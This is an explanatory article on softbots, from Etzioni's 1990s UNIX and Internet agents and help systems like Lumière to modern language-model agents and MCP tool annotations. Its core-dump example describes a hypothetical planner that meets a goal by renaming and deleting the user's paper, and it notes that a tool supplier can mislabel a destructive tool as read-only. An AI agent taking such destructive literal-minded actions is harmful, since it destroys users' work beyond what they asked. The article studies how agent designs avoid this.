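# Softbots: software agents that act for a user through existing tools, and the safety of letting them act

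## What a softbot is

A softbot (short for "software robot") is a program that takes a person's request, works out how to satisfy it, and carries it out using commands and services that already exist on a computer or network. The term comes from a project that computer scientist Oren Etzioni began at the University of Washington in autumn 1991. His group built softbots first for UNIX, an operating system that people then controlled mostly by typing short commands, and later for the Internet. The group also asked what would stop a softbot from harming its user while following the user's own orders. Since 2025, several large companies have offered the public similar programs, usually called "AI agents".

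### The vocabulary, with one example

*Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began circulating in November 1992 and revised in 1994, gives a typical job for their softbot: at midnight, compress every file that is larger than 10 megabytes and that nobody has modified for more than a week. A user might want this when a disk is filling up, because compressed files take less space, though they must be expanded again before use.

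The agent is the program that does the job. Its environment is whatever it can inspect or alter, including files and directories, printers, the list of people logged in, and other machines on the network. The goal is the state the owner wants, in this case every large old file compressed, without specifying how to get there. To find the files, the agent can run `ls`, the UNIX command that lists a directory. This command is a sensor because it returns information without changing the files. The command `compress` changes files, so it is an effector. The planner is the part of the program that searches for a sequence of commands that will achieve the goal. Here the sequence is roughly to go to a directory, list it, check sizes and dates, compress the files that qualify, and move on to the next directory.

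A softbot, in the report's definition, "interacts with a software environment by issuing commands and interpreting the environment's feedback". Interpreting feedback matters as much as issuing commands, because no program can hold a complete and correct picture of a large computer system. The system is too big, and people keep renaming files, logging out and connecting new machines. A list of large old files that was right at eleven o'clock may be wrong by midnight, so the agent has to check the system both before and after it acts.

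### From UNIX to the Internet

The group's UNIX softbot, Rodney, had four parts: a goal manager, a planner, a model manager and an executor. The goal manager passed the user's requests to the planner. The model manager stored the information Rodney currently treated as true, along with formal descriptions of the commands it could use (later work calls these action schemas). The executor sent commands to the UNIX shell, the program that reads and runs typed commands, and interpreted the results. By 1994 the group had written descriptions of more than forty commands. Besides the midnight compression job, Rodney could keep every file in a shared directory readable by the whole group, or watch a bulletin board and display any post containing the word "bicycle". The group was still planning mail filtering and intrusion detection.

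Moving to the Internet mostly meant giving the softbot more sensors and effectors. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a softbot that could transfer files with `ftp`, log in to remote machines with `telnet`, send mail, and consult directories. In one example, it searches for the e-mail address of a researcher, David McAllester. A service called `netfind` could supply the address, but only if given McAllester's institution or city. The softbot would therefore search bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, take his institution from the report, and feed that to `netfind`. The planner could assemble this procedure from what each service needed and returned, so nobody had to write it in advance.

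According to the same article, a softbot should be safe (refuse destructive changes), tidy (leave things as close as possible to how it found them), thrifty (limit its use of valuable resources) and vigilant (block human actions that have unintended consequences). The article refers readers to the companion paper on a "first law of robotics" for ideas that the group had partly formalized but not yet implemented.

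A year later, in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) compared their softbot to a hotel concierge, who handles a guest's request from start to finish. They acknowledged that the prototype rarely ran for more than a few days without a restart and that it depended on a large body of hand-written rules to keep the planner from searching in useless directions. The softbots the group then put on the web were much narrower. MetaCrawler (1995) sent one query to several search engines and merged the answers, and Shopbot (1997) compared prices across online stores.

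### Why software and not robots

Etzioni chose software partly in opposition to the research programme of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who held that AI research should be based on mobile robots. The UNIX softbot shares Brooks's first name. *New Approaches to Robotics* sets out his approach, in which intelligence comes from networks of simple elements that tie sensing closely to action. Brooks wanted systems to be situated, meaning that they deal directly with the world as it changes, and embodied, meaning that they have a physical body in it. His example of something situated but not embodied was an airline reservation system, and the same description fits a softbot.

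Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research, even for people who want complete agents in real environments. He argued that software costs little to build and experiment on, and that another laboratory can run the same program to check the result. Robot builders spend much of their effort on noisy sensors and the mechanics of movement, whereas a softbot can get exact file names by running `ls`. He also argued that software environments can be realistic. Researchers had long tested planners on toy worlds of stacked blocks, which they could always simplify until their method worked, but Etzioni's group had not designed UNIX and had to take it as it was.

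The practical case is hard to dispute, but the low cost of software does not establish that perception and mobility are "peripheral", a claim Brooks disputed. Etzioni had a better argument in the problems his group had to study because of the softbot, such as how to plan when most of the relevant facts are missing and how to mix planning with action. He also offered software environments as a complement to robots, which is a milder claim than the slogan. Working in real software environments makes a planner's mistakes more serious, because an error on a working file system can lose somebody's file, while one in a blocks world only misplaces a simulated block.

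### Eight properties and some hard cases

Almost any program issues commands of some sort, so the bare definition lets in too much. Etzioni and colleagues expected the objection that a shell script or even a computer virus would count, and answered it with a list of eight properties:

1. Goal-directed behaviour. The softbot pursues explicit goals, so a person can "program" it by stating one.
2. Planning, execution and error recovery. It combines the actions it knows into sequences, runs them, monitors progress and tries to recover when something fails.
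3. Declarative knowledge. It stores what it knows (for example, what `compress` does to a file) as statements that it can reuse in many tasks.
4. Learning and adaptation. It picks up new commands, the locations of files and the preferences of its users.
5. Continuous operation. It stays running, and so has to survive and coexist with other programs.
6. Natural-language processing. Much of what a softbot could learn about UNIX sits in manual pages written in English.
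7. Communication and cooperation, with people and with other softbots.
8. Mobility and cloning. It can log in to another machine, copy itself there and start the copy.

They consider it useful to call a program a softbot to the extent that it has these capabilities, and they set no threshold. They added that their own softbots had "only a small (but growing!) subset" of the capabilities. Learning, for instance, was still future work.

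Etzioni and Weld boast that a softbot is "worth a thousand shell scripts". A shell script is a file of commands that the shell runs in order. It can interpret feedback in a limited way, by checking what a command returned and branching accordingly. But the file contains only the steps, not the programmer's goal, so the script cannot find another way to reach that goal when it meets a problem the programmer did not foresee, such as a renamed directory or a full disk.

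The midnight compression job makes the comparison awkward, though, because an experienced UNIX user could write it as a one-line script and have the system's scheduler run it every night. Nwana's survey *Software agents* (1996) quotes a similar complaint from Foner, who wrote in 1993 that most commercial "agents" were "barely autonomous, unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". Nwana treats "softbot" as one of many synonyms for agent and sees no chance of researchers ever agreeing on a definition. The reasonable answer to the complaint is that the task doesn't determine whether a program is a softbot. A script and a softbot may compress the same files on the same night, but only the softbot could have worked out how from a statement of the goal, or could take a different goal the next day.

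A virus has some of the eight properties. It copies itself, which covers a good part of property 8, and it may stay active for a long time. It is still a poor example of a softbot because it does not plan and has no explicit goals that anyone can set. But a virus that could reason its way through a company's network to steal files would fit the list very well, because none of the properties requires a softbot to serve the person whose computer it runs on. Etzioni and Weld added the missing requirement in their 1995 survey, which defined an agent as "someone who acts on your behalf".

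A mail filter senses incoming messages and acts on them by sorting or deleting them, and some filters of the 1990s also learned from their users. Etzioni and Weld grouped mail filters with meeting schedulers as "task-specific" bots, which were useful but lacked a planner and a rich language for stating goals. The group also had mail filtering in mind as one of many goals for Rodney.

Search engines don't qualify as softbots because they sense but barely act. The 1995 survey called Lycos, WebCrawler and InfoSeek "indexing agents" and compared them to taxi drivers, who take the passenger to an address and leave. Such an engine scanned over a million documents without supervision, far more than any softbot, but it changed nothing for the user beyond showing a list. Etzioni and colleagues considered the UNIX Consultant, an earlier program, "not a softbot" for a similar reason, since it answered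 questions about UNIX but ran no commands.

The UNIX report presented mobility, one of the eight properties, as an advantage over hardware, since a softbot can clone itself and a robot cannot. But by 1995 Etzioni and Weld wrote that their softbot was not mobile and that they saw no reason for it to be. It could already work on distant machines through `telnet` and `ftp`. Moving might also make it harder to keep the user's goals and preferences confidential, because the softbot would have to carry them to someone else's computer.

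### What replaced the planner

After 2022, developers began to build agents around large language models, which are programs trained on text to predict how a text continues. The model takes a request in ordinary language, picks a command, reads the result, and picks the next command until it determines that the job is finished. Nobody has to describe each command in logic first, because the model was trained on a lot of text about commands. However, there is no proof that the steps a language model chooses will reach the goal, whereas the planners of 1994 came with a proof that any plan they produced would do so if the command descriptions were correct.

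Many of these agents also work through the screen, using a mouse and keyboard as a person does. This approach is older than language models. *User Interface Softbots*, a demonstration from 2000, was about agents that operated ordinary applications through their windows and menus, without access to the source code or a special programming interface.

Product names change quickly. OpenAI replaced Operator, its first browser agent, with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and has since retired that for ChatGPT Work, which launched in July 2026, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI added Dots, personal agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Business Today's *Claude Duet vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT Work vs Meta Muse* describes three rivals: Anthropic's Claude Duet (still a preview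 with a waiting list in October 2026), xAI's Grok Bot and Meta's Muse. In November Google updated its Gemini app for the Mac to work with local files, Mac applications and websites, according to The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*. Apple has only a plan so far, which The Tech Portal's *Apple could make its own AI agent to operate your Mac* (2026) reports from job listings.

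All the released products fit the bare definition, and by the companies' own descriptions they fit much of the longer list too. They take goals, carry out tasks with many steps and handle plain English, which Rodney could not. Several keep working in the background. It is doubtful that they have declarative knowledge, because most of a language model's knowledge is stored in numerical weights rather than in statements that people can read or correct. Tests are needed to show how well the products plan and recover from errors, since company descriptions are weak evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* noted that Dots stumbled a few times in its launch demonstration.

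On mobility, the industry has largely followed the 1995 view. Dots, Muse and Grok Bot each stay on a cloud computer and reach the user's accounts from there. That computer belongs to a company rather than the user, so the worry about confidentiality remains. When a Dot has no task, it does background research under a restriction that OpenAI calls read-only. In the UNIX report's terms, it can then use some of its sensors but not its effectors. It may look through connected apps, but it may not send messages, change anything in those apps, or control the browser or computer on its own.

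## Giving advice and taking action

People call a helpful program "active" for two reasons. In research on help systems, an active system offers help unasked, while a passive one waits for the user to ask. *Adaptive Help Systems*, a short overview of the field from the University of Pittsburgh, takes this distinction from the computer scientist Gerhard Fischer. People also call a program active if it runs commands itself. A program can have just one of these properties, both or neither, which gives four combinations. In the table, PASSIVIST, ACTIVIST, the UNIX Consultant and Lumière are help systems from the 1980s and 1990s, and Rodney is the University of Washington's UNIX softbot.

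| | The user starts the exchange | The program starts the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **The user runs the command** | PASSIVIST, UNIX Consultant | ACTIVIST, Lumière |
| **The program runs the command** | Rodney, printing a file on request | Rodney, keeping a shared directory readable by the group |

Rodney, the example in the bottom right cell, changed the files in the shared directory without a new request each time, but a user had given it a standing order beforehand. Etzioni and colleagues wrote a language for such orders, which let a user attach an action to an event (send me mail when Neal logs in) or ask Rodney to maintain a condition indefinitely. Rodney's goal manager periodically went through its list of events and used the planner to check whether any had happened. A purer example would be a program that guesses what its user wants and does it without any order. In *Lumiere Project*,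 an account of the help system he worked on at Microsoft, Horvitz mentions exploring "autonomous actions" in later versions but gives no details.

### Passive and active help

In 1984, researchers at the University of Stuttgart had two companion help systems for a text editor called BISY. The passive one, PASSIVIST, answered questions the user asked in ordinary language, then guided her through the answer one keystroke at a time. This is about as close as a help system can come to doing the job itself, but the user still pressed every key and could stop at any point.

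ACTIVIST watched the user edit and offered advice without being asked. It had 20 "plan specialists", routines that each recognized one thing a user might be trying to do, such as deleting a word, and checked whether she was doing it well. ACTIVIST kept a separate count of poor performance for each plan, so someone who was good at moving the cursor but bad at deleting could get advice only about deleting. It also limited how often it interrupted.

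The main argument for active help is that people can't ask about a command they have never heard of. Finin's *Providing Help and Advice in Task Oriented Systems* describes users who learn a few basic commands, find them enough for most jobs, and never learn more. The paper also describes WIZARD, a program that ran on the VAX/VMS operating system and contained a catalogue of "bad plans" that beginners often use. If someone copied a file to a new name and then deleted the original, WIZARD displayed a message explaining that `RENAME` would have been more direct.

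Recognizing a bad plan is hard because the copying and the deleting may be far apart in a session, the commands in between may change the user's goal, and the same two commands may belong to several different plans. Before giving advice, WIZARD checked whether the user had already seen it, and it displayed the advice in a separate window that she could ignore. Virvou, Jones and Millington also found a role for active help when they studied UNIX users at an academic site. In *Virtues and Problems of an Active Help System for UNIX*, they concluded that such help would need a model of each user.

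### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993 to infer users' needs from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program that covered about 40 problems a user might have.

The prototype converted mouse and keyboard events into observations, such as a search through several menus, a pause after a burst of activity, or an undo command. Experts had estimated how probable each observation would be if the user had a given problem. The program then used these estimates to work backwards from the observations to the problem. In outline, the calculation is Bayes' rule:

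P(problem | observations) ∝ P(problem) × P(observations | problem)

The calculation gave less weight to old evidence. A user's action had its full effect for a set time or number of further actions, and then its effect decayed to zero. For exponential decay, the experts chose a half-life measured in user actions.

The program also calculated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. When the probability passed a threshold, which she could adjust with a slider, a small window appeared with suggestions. If she ignored it, the window displayed "Sorry for the Bother" and closed, and it did not reappear until the most likely topics had changed.

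Microsoft shipped a descendant of this system in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was a paperclip called Clippy. The Assistant's models covered up to thousands of user goals in each Office application, but they were shallower than the prototype's. The Assistant kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only their most recent actions, and did not calculate whether they wanted help. Users saw the results of the Bayesian inference only when they asked. According to Horvitz, the tips that popped up unasked came from fairly simple rules that the Office team had added, and the researchers worried as soon as they heard of the plan that these tips would distract people.

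In April 2001 Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would come with the Assistant switched off, saying the new software was so easy to use that nobody needed it. Users could turn it back on until Office 2007 removed it, according to Tom's Hardware. Clippy's failure is weak evidence against active help in general, because the product lacked the part of Lumière that judged when to interrupt. But Horvitz is defending his own team's design here, and since Office 97 shipped without that part, we can only guess whether the public would have liked Clippy better with it.

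### Tests of active help

In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko asked whether people dislike all interruptions or only bad ones. They had 49 students make 25 changes to a document in an unfamiliar text editor that had no menus or mouse, so every command was a key combination. One group had a printed manual. A second group could ask an animated face on the screen questions aloud. A third group had the same face, but it also offered suggestions without being asked.

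A hidden experimenter chose the face's words, a method called "Wizard of Oz" because participants believe they are dealing with a machine. The experimenter could volunteer a command only if the participant was working inefficiently or her next step was predictable, and could never volunteer the same command twice.

All three groups did about equally well. They took on average 874 seconds with volunteered suggestions, 869 with answers only and 805 with the manual, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ reliably in how many commands they issued or later remembered. But 12 of the 15 students who received suggestions reacted favourably to them, and on the whole the group disagreed that the face was intrusive or annoying. Of the 18 students whose face only answered questions, just four liked the idea of adding suggestions. Every participant knew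 Clippy, and their opinions of it were strongly negative, so Xiao and colleagues suspect that bad memories of it shaped the answers of students who had not tried the suggestions.

Other experiments are more favourable to active help. Davis (1998), in *Active help found beneficial in wizard of oz study*, reports that users of a job-scheduling program liked active help and performed better with it than people who had none. Xiao and colleagues also describe an earlier test of COACH, a system for people learning the programming language Lisp, in which people given unrequested advice wrote five times as many functions as people who were not. But they also cite an experiment by Rickenberg and Reeves in which users made more mistakes and felt more anxious when an on-screen character monitored them than when it ignored them.

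It seems that people can welcome unasked advice if it is competent and well timed, and that how much it helps their work depends on the task. The *Be Quiet?* experiment cannot show what wrong advice does, because the hidden experimenter knew every command in the editor. Xiao and colleagues proposed a follow-up with deliberately worse advice.

### Why the UNIX Consultant was not a softbot

The UNIX Consultant (UC), a program from the University of California, Berkeley, answered beginners' questions about UNIX in English. It tried to work out why the user was asking. If she asked whether `rn` is used to rename files, UC told her that `rn` is for reading news and added that `mv` renames files.

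UC did not rename the file for her. If a user asked it to tell her who was on the system, it told her how to find out. Wilensky, Chin and colleagues present this as a form of teaching in *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, with UC adopting a somewhat different goal from the one the user stated. They wanted people to learn the existing system, and a program that carried out requests would have replaced it. Rodney did carry out requests. When a user asked it to print a file, it looked up her preferred printer, sent the file there with `lpr`, and notified her if the paper ran out or when the job was finished.

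Wilensky and colleagues thought it misleading to call UC an interface. They saw an interface as only a conduit for information and UC as an agent with its own goals, which could override the user's, as when it refused to explain how to crash the system. Etzioni and colleagues still called UC "a sophisticated natural-language interface" because it ran no commands and so could not explore its environment. It could explain how to list a directory but could not list one to see what was there.

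The two groups used "agent" to mean different things. UC chose what to tell the user, while Rodney chose which commands to run. The Washington group's test is more useful for questions of safety, because a program with goals but no effectors can damage a file only by getting someone else to do it.

### Why acting is riskier than advising

The argument that softbots need more safeguards than help systems has three premises:

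1. Advice passes through a person before it takes effect. She can read it, doubt it and decide against it.
2. A help system that fails leaves the user where she was. If it has no answer, her files are unchanged and she can still look in the manual.
3. An effector removes both protections. A command takes effect as soon as the program issues it, and a failure halfway through a job can leave some files changed and others not.

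If all three are true, the same misunderstanding will tend to do more harm in a softbot than in an adviser. An adviser can rely on the user to catch some of its mistakes, but a softbot has to catch them itself or have some other check before it acts.

The second premise resembles a point that Wilensky and colleagues made about UC, but theirs was narrower. They called their task "fail-soft" because a consultant can be useful even if it cannot help every time. If asked something very specific, it can tell the user where to look. An interface that stands between the user and the computer has to meet a higher standard, because the user has "little recourse" when it fails to process a request correctly. Their argument was about how much a program must be able to do before it is worth having. It covers questions that UC could not answer, but not questions that it answered wrongly.

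An imaginary conversation from a 1984 article about UC shows why wrong answers matter. A user says she is trying to get more disk space. A "naive interface", which understands language but has no common sense, tells her to type `rm *`. This UNIX command would free some space by deleting every ordinary file in the current directory. In *be glad your version doesn't do this*, a message to a UNIX mailing list, Arens (1984) quotes the passage at length because another member had misunderstood it.

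The first premise holds in this example, since the files are safe until the user types the command. A softbot that took the request just as literally would already have deleted them. But the protection depends on what the user knows, and UC was for beginners. A user who needs to ask how to free disk space probably won't immediately see what is wrong with `rm *`.

The second premise is weaker than the first. A user who trusts this answer loses her files, whereas getting no answer would have left her no worse off. "Fail-soft" therefore describes a help system accurately only if it fails by giving no answer, rather than by confidently giving a wrong one.

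The 1984 article's solution was to have the program infer goals the user does not mention. A person who wants more disk space usually also wants to keep her work, so a better answer would be to suggest deleting files she doesn't need or asking the system manager for more storage. A softbot needs to make the same inference before it runs anything.

Microsoft's early studies for Lumière offer some evidence of how people respond to bad advice. Experts in a separate room watched people work on Excel tasks and typed suggestions, which appeared on a second screen. Although the participants knew that the help system was experimental, they usually examined the advice carefully and often took it seriously when it was wrong. Many began to experiment with the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, so they sent more advice of the same kind.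 Horvitz and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the participants lost time but no files. Still, the studies suggest that bad advice can leave users worse off than before, and that reading it carefully is not enough to protect someone who lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake.

Chatbots weaken the protection further. If a user pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal (the window in which she types UNIX commands) without reading it, the result is nearly the same as if the chatbot had run the command itself. Some terminals run a pasted line immediately if it ends with a line break. The user still chooses the machine and the directory, though, and she can see the output of one command before she pastes the next. A softbot that compresses files at midnight may run a long series of commands while its owner is asleep. The first premise is therefore a matter of degree. A person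 between the program and the computer provides some protection, and how much depends on her knowledge, her attention and the number of commands she has to check.

Keeping a person in that position also has drawbacks. Etzioni and Weld built their 1995 survey around a comparison between using the Internet, then popularly called the "Information Superhighway", and travel. They compared badly designed "tour guides", programs that recommend which web link to follow next, to backseat drivers who end up "constantly making annoying suggestions" while the user does all the driving. They likened search engines to taxi drivers, who could drop the user at the wrong address. Their model for the softbot was a concierge, who saves the user the trip.

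Etzioni and Weld expected people to prefer the concierge for any task they do not enjoy. Their main example was searching large networks for information. They were skeptical of charming advisers and predicted that Bob, a Microsoft product built around cartoon characters, would die out for the same reason consumers had rejected talking cars. The Office Assistant's later decline fits that prediction, although the *Be Quiet?* experiment suggests that the quality of the advice also matters.

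The concierge also gives the user the fewest chances to catch a mistake. She can ignore a backseat driver's bad suggestions, but she may find out what a concierge has done only after it has finished. Etzioni and Weld listed safety as an unsolved research problem. They wrote that a powerful software agent is "more dangerous than desirable" unless there is some guarantee that it will respect its owner's goals and interests.

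## Commands as sensors and effectors

A softbot can respect its owner's interests only if it can predict what a command will do before running it. UNIX does not describe its commands in a form a program can use, because the manual pages are in English and the names `ls` and `rm` don't indicate that one lists files and the other deletes them. Etzioni's group therefore wrote an action schema for each command by hand. Etzioni and Weld required a schema to describe how the softbot can run the command and what effect this will have.

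### Two schemas, line by line

The table below shows the softbot's schema for `netfind`, the service that could supply David McAllester's e-mail address. A question mark indicates a value that the planner needs before it runs the command. An exclamation mark indicates a run-time variable, which gets its value only when the command runs.

| Part | Line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Needed first | `current.shell csh` | The softbot is typing into the C shell, one of several UNIX shells |
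| Needed first | `isa netfind.server ?server` | It has a machine that offers the `netfind` service |
| Needed first | `firstname ?person ?firstname` | It has the person's first name |
| Needed first | `lastname ?person ?lastname` | It has the last name |
| Needed first | `person.city` or `person.institution`, with the value `?keyword` | It has a city or an institution to search with |
| Result | `userid ?person !userid` | `netfind` returns the person's user name |
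| Result | `person.machine ?person !machine` | It also returns the machine where the person has an account |

An e-mail address combines a user name and a machine name. Before it has either value, the planner can use run-time variables to plan a step that sends mail to `!userid` at `!machine`.

The line with two alternatives led the softbot to look for McAllester's technical report. The planner could find that route by itself, but only after somebody had written the schemas for `netfind` and the bibliographic search. Each new Internet service required another schema and rules to guide the planner's search.

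The command `wc` counts the characters, words and lines in a file. Its schema is written in UWL, a language for planners that lack some of the facts. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) describes UWL in full. Logicians already had more expressive languages for describing what an agent knows. According to Etzioni and colleagues, none of these had led to a working planner, so they settled for a less expressive one.

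| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `find-out (isa file.object ?file)` | Check that the thing to count is a file |
| `find-out (isa directory.object ?dir)` | Check that `?dir` is a directory |
| `find-out (name ?file ?name)` | Learn the file's name |
| `find-out (parent.directory ?file ?dir)` | Learn which directory contains the file |
| `satisfy (protection ?file readable)` | Make sure the softbot has permission to read it |
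| `satisfy (current.directory softbot ?dir)` | Make sure the softbot is in that directory |
| `observe (character.count ?file !char)` | Running `wc` reveals the number of characters |
| `observe (word.count ?file !word)` | It reveals the number of words |
| `observe (line.count ?file !line)` | It reveals the number of lines |

A `find-out` goal requires the softbot to learn whether something is true without changing it. A `satisfy` goal allows any method, including making the thing true. The choice matters even for a harmless command like `wc`. The `wc` schema requires the softbot and the file to be in the same directory, which the softbot could arrange by going to the file or by moving the file to itself. Because the file's location comes under `find-out` and the softbot's own location under `satisfy`, it may go to the file but not move it. The line about permission is looser and, as written,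 lets Rodney change a file's permissions in order to count its words.

A schema also needs a connection to the real command. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives a schema for `ls` that ends with two lines for this purpose. The first sends `ls -a` to the shell. The second names a small function that reads the output and extracts each file, its name and its path as facts the softbot can plan with.

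### True, false and unknown

Planners for toy worlds usually treated any fact missing from their records as false. A softbot that did this would conclude that any file it had not yet looked for did not exist. UWL therefore allows a statement to be true, false or unknown. A statement is unknown if the softbot's starting information does not mention it and no later step has established whether it is true.

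UWL also distinguishes commands' `cause` effects, which change the world, from their `observe` effects, which change only the softbot's information. A softbot can learn whether a statement is true, as when it runs `ping twain` to find out whether the machine called twain is running. It can also learn which objects fit a description, as when it runs `ls` to find out which files a directory contains.

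A `cause` effect can also make something unknown. Compressing a file changes its length to a number that nobody can predict exactly, so the schema for `compress` sets the length to unknown. If the softbot had earlier recorded the length of every file in the file's directory, its list is no longer complete.

A softbot that treats every missing fact as unknown, the third truth value, can never conclude that a file is absent. Golden and colleagues solved this by keeping separate records of where the softbot's information is complete. After running `ls -a` in the directory `/tex`, the softbot stores the names it found and a statement that the list is complete. If it later needs to know whether `foo` is in `/tex`, it first looks for `foo` among the stored facts. If `foo` is missing, it checks whether its information about `/tex` is complete. If so, the answer is false, and otherwise it is unknown.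 Since other people can add files at any time, the softbot also gives its beliefs expiry times.

### The file named core-dump

When a program crashes, UNIX can save the contents of the program's memory in a file called a core dump. These files can be large, and people who don't need one to find the fault often delete it. Suppose a user wants the softbot to find the file named `core-dump` and then delete it. Etzioni and colleagues use this case to show why a planner needs `find-out`. Without it, the job could go like this:

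1. The planner receives the goal that some file should have the name `core-dump`.
2. It searches its schemas for commands with a matching effect. `ls` can reveal a file with that name, and `mv` can give that name to a file.
3. Nothing rules out `mv`, so the planner renames `paper.tex`, a paper the user is writing, to `core-dump`. The goal is now true.
4. The next step deletes the file named `core-dump`.

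The user has lost her paper, and the real core dump, if there was one in another directory, is still taking up space. The fault lies in how the goal represented the request. The user mentioned the name to identify a particular file, but the goal treated it as a condition for the planner to make true. The commands worked correctly, and the planner's logic was valid. Renaming may even look like the better plan, since it takes one command and a search could take hundreds.

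With `find-out`, Rodney normally uses only `observe` effects to reach the goal, so `mv` no longer qualifies and the softbot has to search. Etzioni and colleagues draw the general rule that when a description is meant to identify an object, the agent should not change the world so that a different object fits it. For example, a concierge with a message for the guest in room 12 should not move someone else into the room and give them the message.

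UWL's last goal type, `hands-off`, forbids the planner from changing a condition. A `hands-off` goal that stopped Rodney from deleting any file would protect `paper.tex`, but it would also make the user's request impossible, since the core dump is a file too. The group's later dont-disturb constraints develop the same idea.

`find-out` also has a limitation. Suppose a user asks the softbot to find the file named `paper.tex` and rename it `kr.tex`. The softbot must not change the name in order to find the file, but it must change it afterwards, and the file can't have both names at the end. Golden's *Leap Before You Look* describes SADL, a successor to UWL that handles this with a goal type called `initially`. An `initially` goal refers to the time of the request, so the softbot must find out which file was named `paper.tex` then. Renaming another file can't help, because that only obscures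 what the name was before. Once the softbot has identified the file, it can rename it.

*Extending Graphplan to Handle Uncertainty & Sensing Actions* (Weld et al., 1998) describes SGP, a planner of a different design that prepares for several possible findings before it runs anything. SGP also separates actions that sense a value from actions that change it. A planner that ignores this distinction can satisfy a request to find something by creating it.

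### Commands that look and change at once

Many commands are both sensors and effectors. UWL handles this by attaching `cause` and `observe` to individual effects, so one schema can contain both. Even `wc` can have a side effect, because many UNIX systems record when somebody last read a file. This is usually harmless, but a nightly job that compresses files nobody has read for a month could skip a file because a softbot ran `wc` on it.

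Opening an e-mail that asks for a read receipt is a less trivial case, because the agent learns what the message contains and the sender learns that someone has opened it. An accurate schema would need an `observe` line for the text and a `cause` line for the receipt. `find-out` would not prevent the receipt, because it protects only the fact the agent is trying to learn, which here is the message's content. The user would need a separate `hands-off` goal about receipts, and that would work only if the schema listed the receipt as an effect. Golden and colleagues' planner required schema writers to specify every effect of a command, so it could not allow for any they left out.

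On the web, the owner of a site decides what a request does. Browsers normally fetch a page with a GET request, which by convention should not change anything the user would care about. But a careless developer can put a delete command behind an ordinary link, and an agent that follows every link to see where it leads would then delete records. A request can also be designed to both return information and change something, as when an airline's site shows a fare and holds the seat for ten minutes.

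A search through compressed files can go wrong in another way. `grep`, a command that searches text, can't read these files properly, so a softbot using it to look for a phrase expands each file first. The search changes nothing, but expanding the files could fill the disk if a midnight job had compressed the large ones to save space. Etzioni and Weld's rule of tidiness covers this case by requiring the softbot to compress the files again afterwards. In SADL, a user can combine `initially` with `satisfy` to require the softbot to restore something to its original state.

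Sometimes an agent can get information only by acting. Golden's example is a safe whose combination the agent does not know. The agent can find out whether a number is right only by dialling it. With enough time it could try them all, but that would be a bad idea if the safe has an alarm. The dialling is the same with or without an alarm, so a schema that described only the dialling would leave out the difference.

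The division between looking and changing therefore works better for individual effects than for whole commands. An agent that assumes all sensor commands are safe will send read receipts and fill disks. To avoid this, it needs someone to write a list of everything each command changes.

### Learning a service without a schema

The web made writing such lists much harder. In *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) point out that HTML, the language of web pages, describes how to display information but not what it means. Shopbot, their price-comparison program, therefore learned to use each store's search form by experiment. It entered a nonsense product name to learn what the store's "not found" page looked like. Then it searched for several popular products and worked out the format of the results.

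Shopbot first discarded forms that asked for details such as a name, address or phone number, because these were clearly not search forms. This rule also kept it away from many forms that could open an account or place an order. Experimenting is a good way to learn about a sensor, since a failed search wastes little more than a page load, but pressing a "Place order" button to learn what it does could place an order the user doesn't want.

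### Tool calls and their labels

A language-model agent can read the English descriptions that Etzioni's group had to translate into logic. A developer gives the model each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments the tool accepts. To make a tool call, the model replies in a fixed format with the tool's name and values for its arguments. An ordinary program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

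The Model Context Protocol is a public standard for connecting AI applications to tools that may belong to other people. In its November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a tool has an input schema, which formally describes its arguments, and may have an output schema, which describes its results. A version of `wc` in this format would take the location of a file and return three numbers. The inputs correspond to UWL's question-mark variables, and the outputs to its run-time variables. But the format has no equivalent of UWL's lines about what must hold before the command runs, or of its list of `cause` effects. A developer can put these in the tool's English description, but the model may not take them into account.

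The closest thing to a formal statement of effects is a set of optional labels called tool annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four that a developer can set to true or false, and gives the default value for each.

| Label | What "true" means | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True |
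| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside systems, such as the web | True |

By default, a client, the part of the AI application that calls the tools, should treat a tool without labels as one that can change things, can destroy them, and is unsafe to run twice. The 1994 planner did the opposite and treated any effect missing from a schema as nonexistent. The protocol's choice is safer when thousands of developers write the descriptions, because some will forget to add labels.

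The labels are also crude. UWL marks each effect separately, while `readOnlyHint` covers a whole tool. If a tool runs any UNIX command the model types, the same label covers both `ls` and `rm`. The labels do not fit the read receipt well either. A developer might honestly label a tool for opening mail as read-only because it leaves the messages unchanged, and a receipt does not destroy anything. At best, `openWorldHint` would indicate that the tool has contact with the outside.

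A more basic problem is that the label comes from whoever supplies the tool. Etzioni's group wrote Rodney's schemas and had no reason to deceive their own program, but the supplier of a tool today may be a stranger. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, applies the same warning to the tool's title. A malicious supplier can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and the protocol cannot prevent this. Labels are therefore most useful for preventing honest mistakes with tools that the user already has other reasons to trust.

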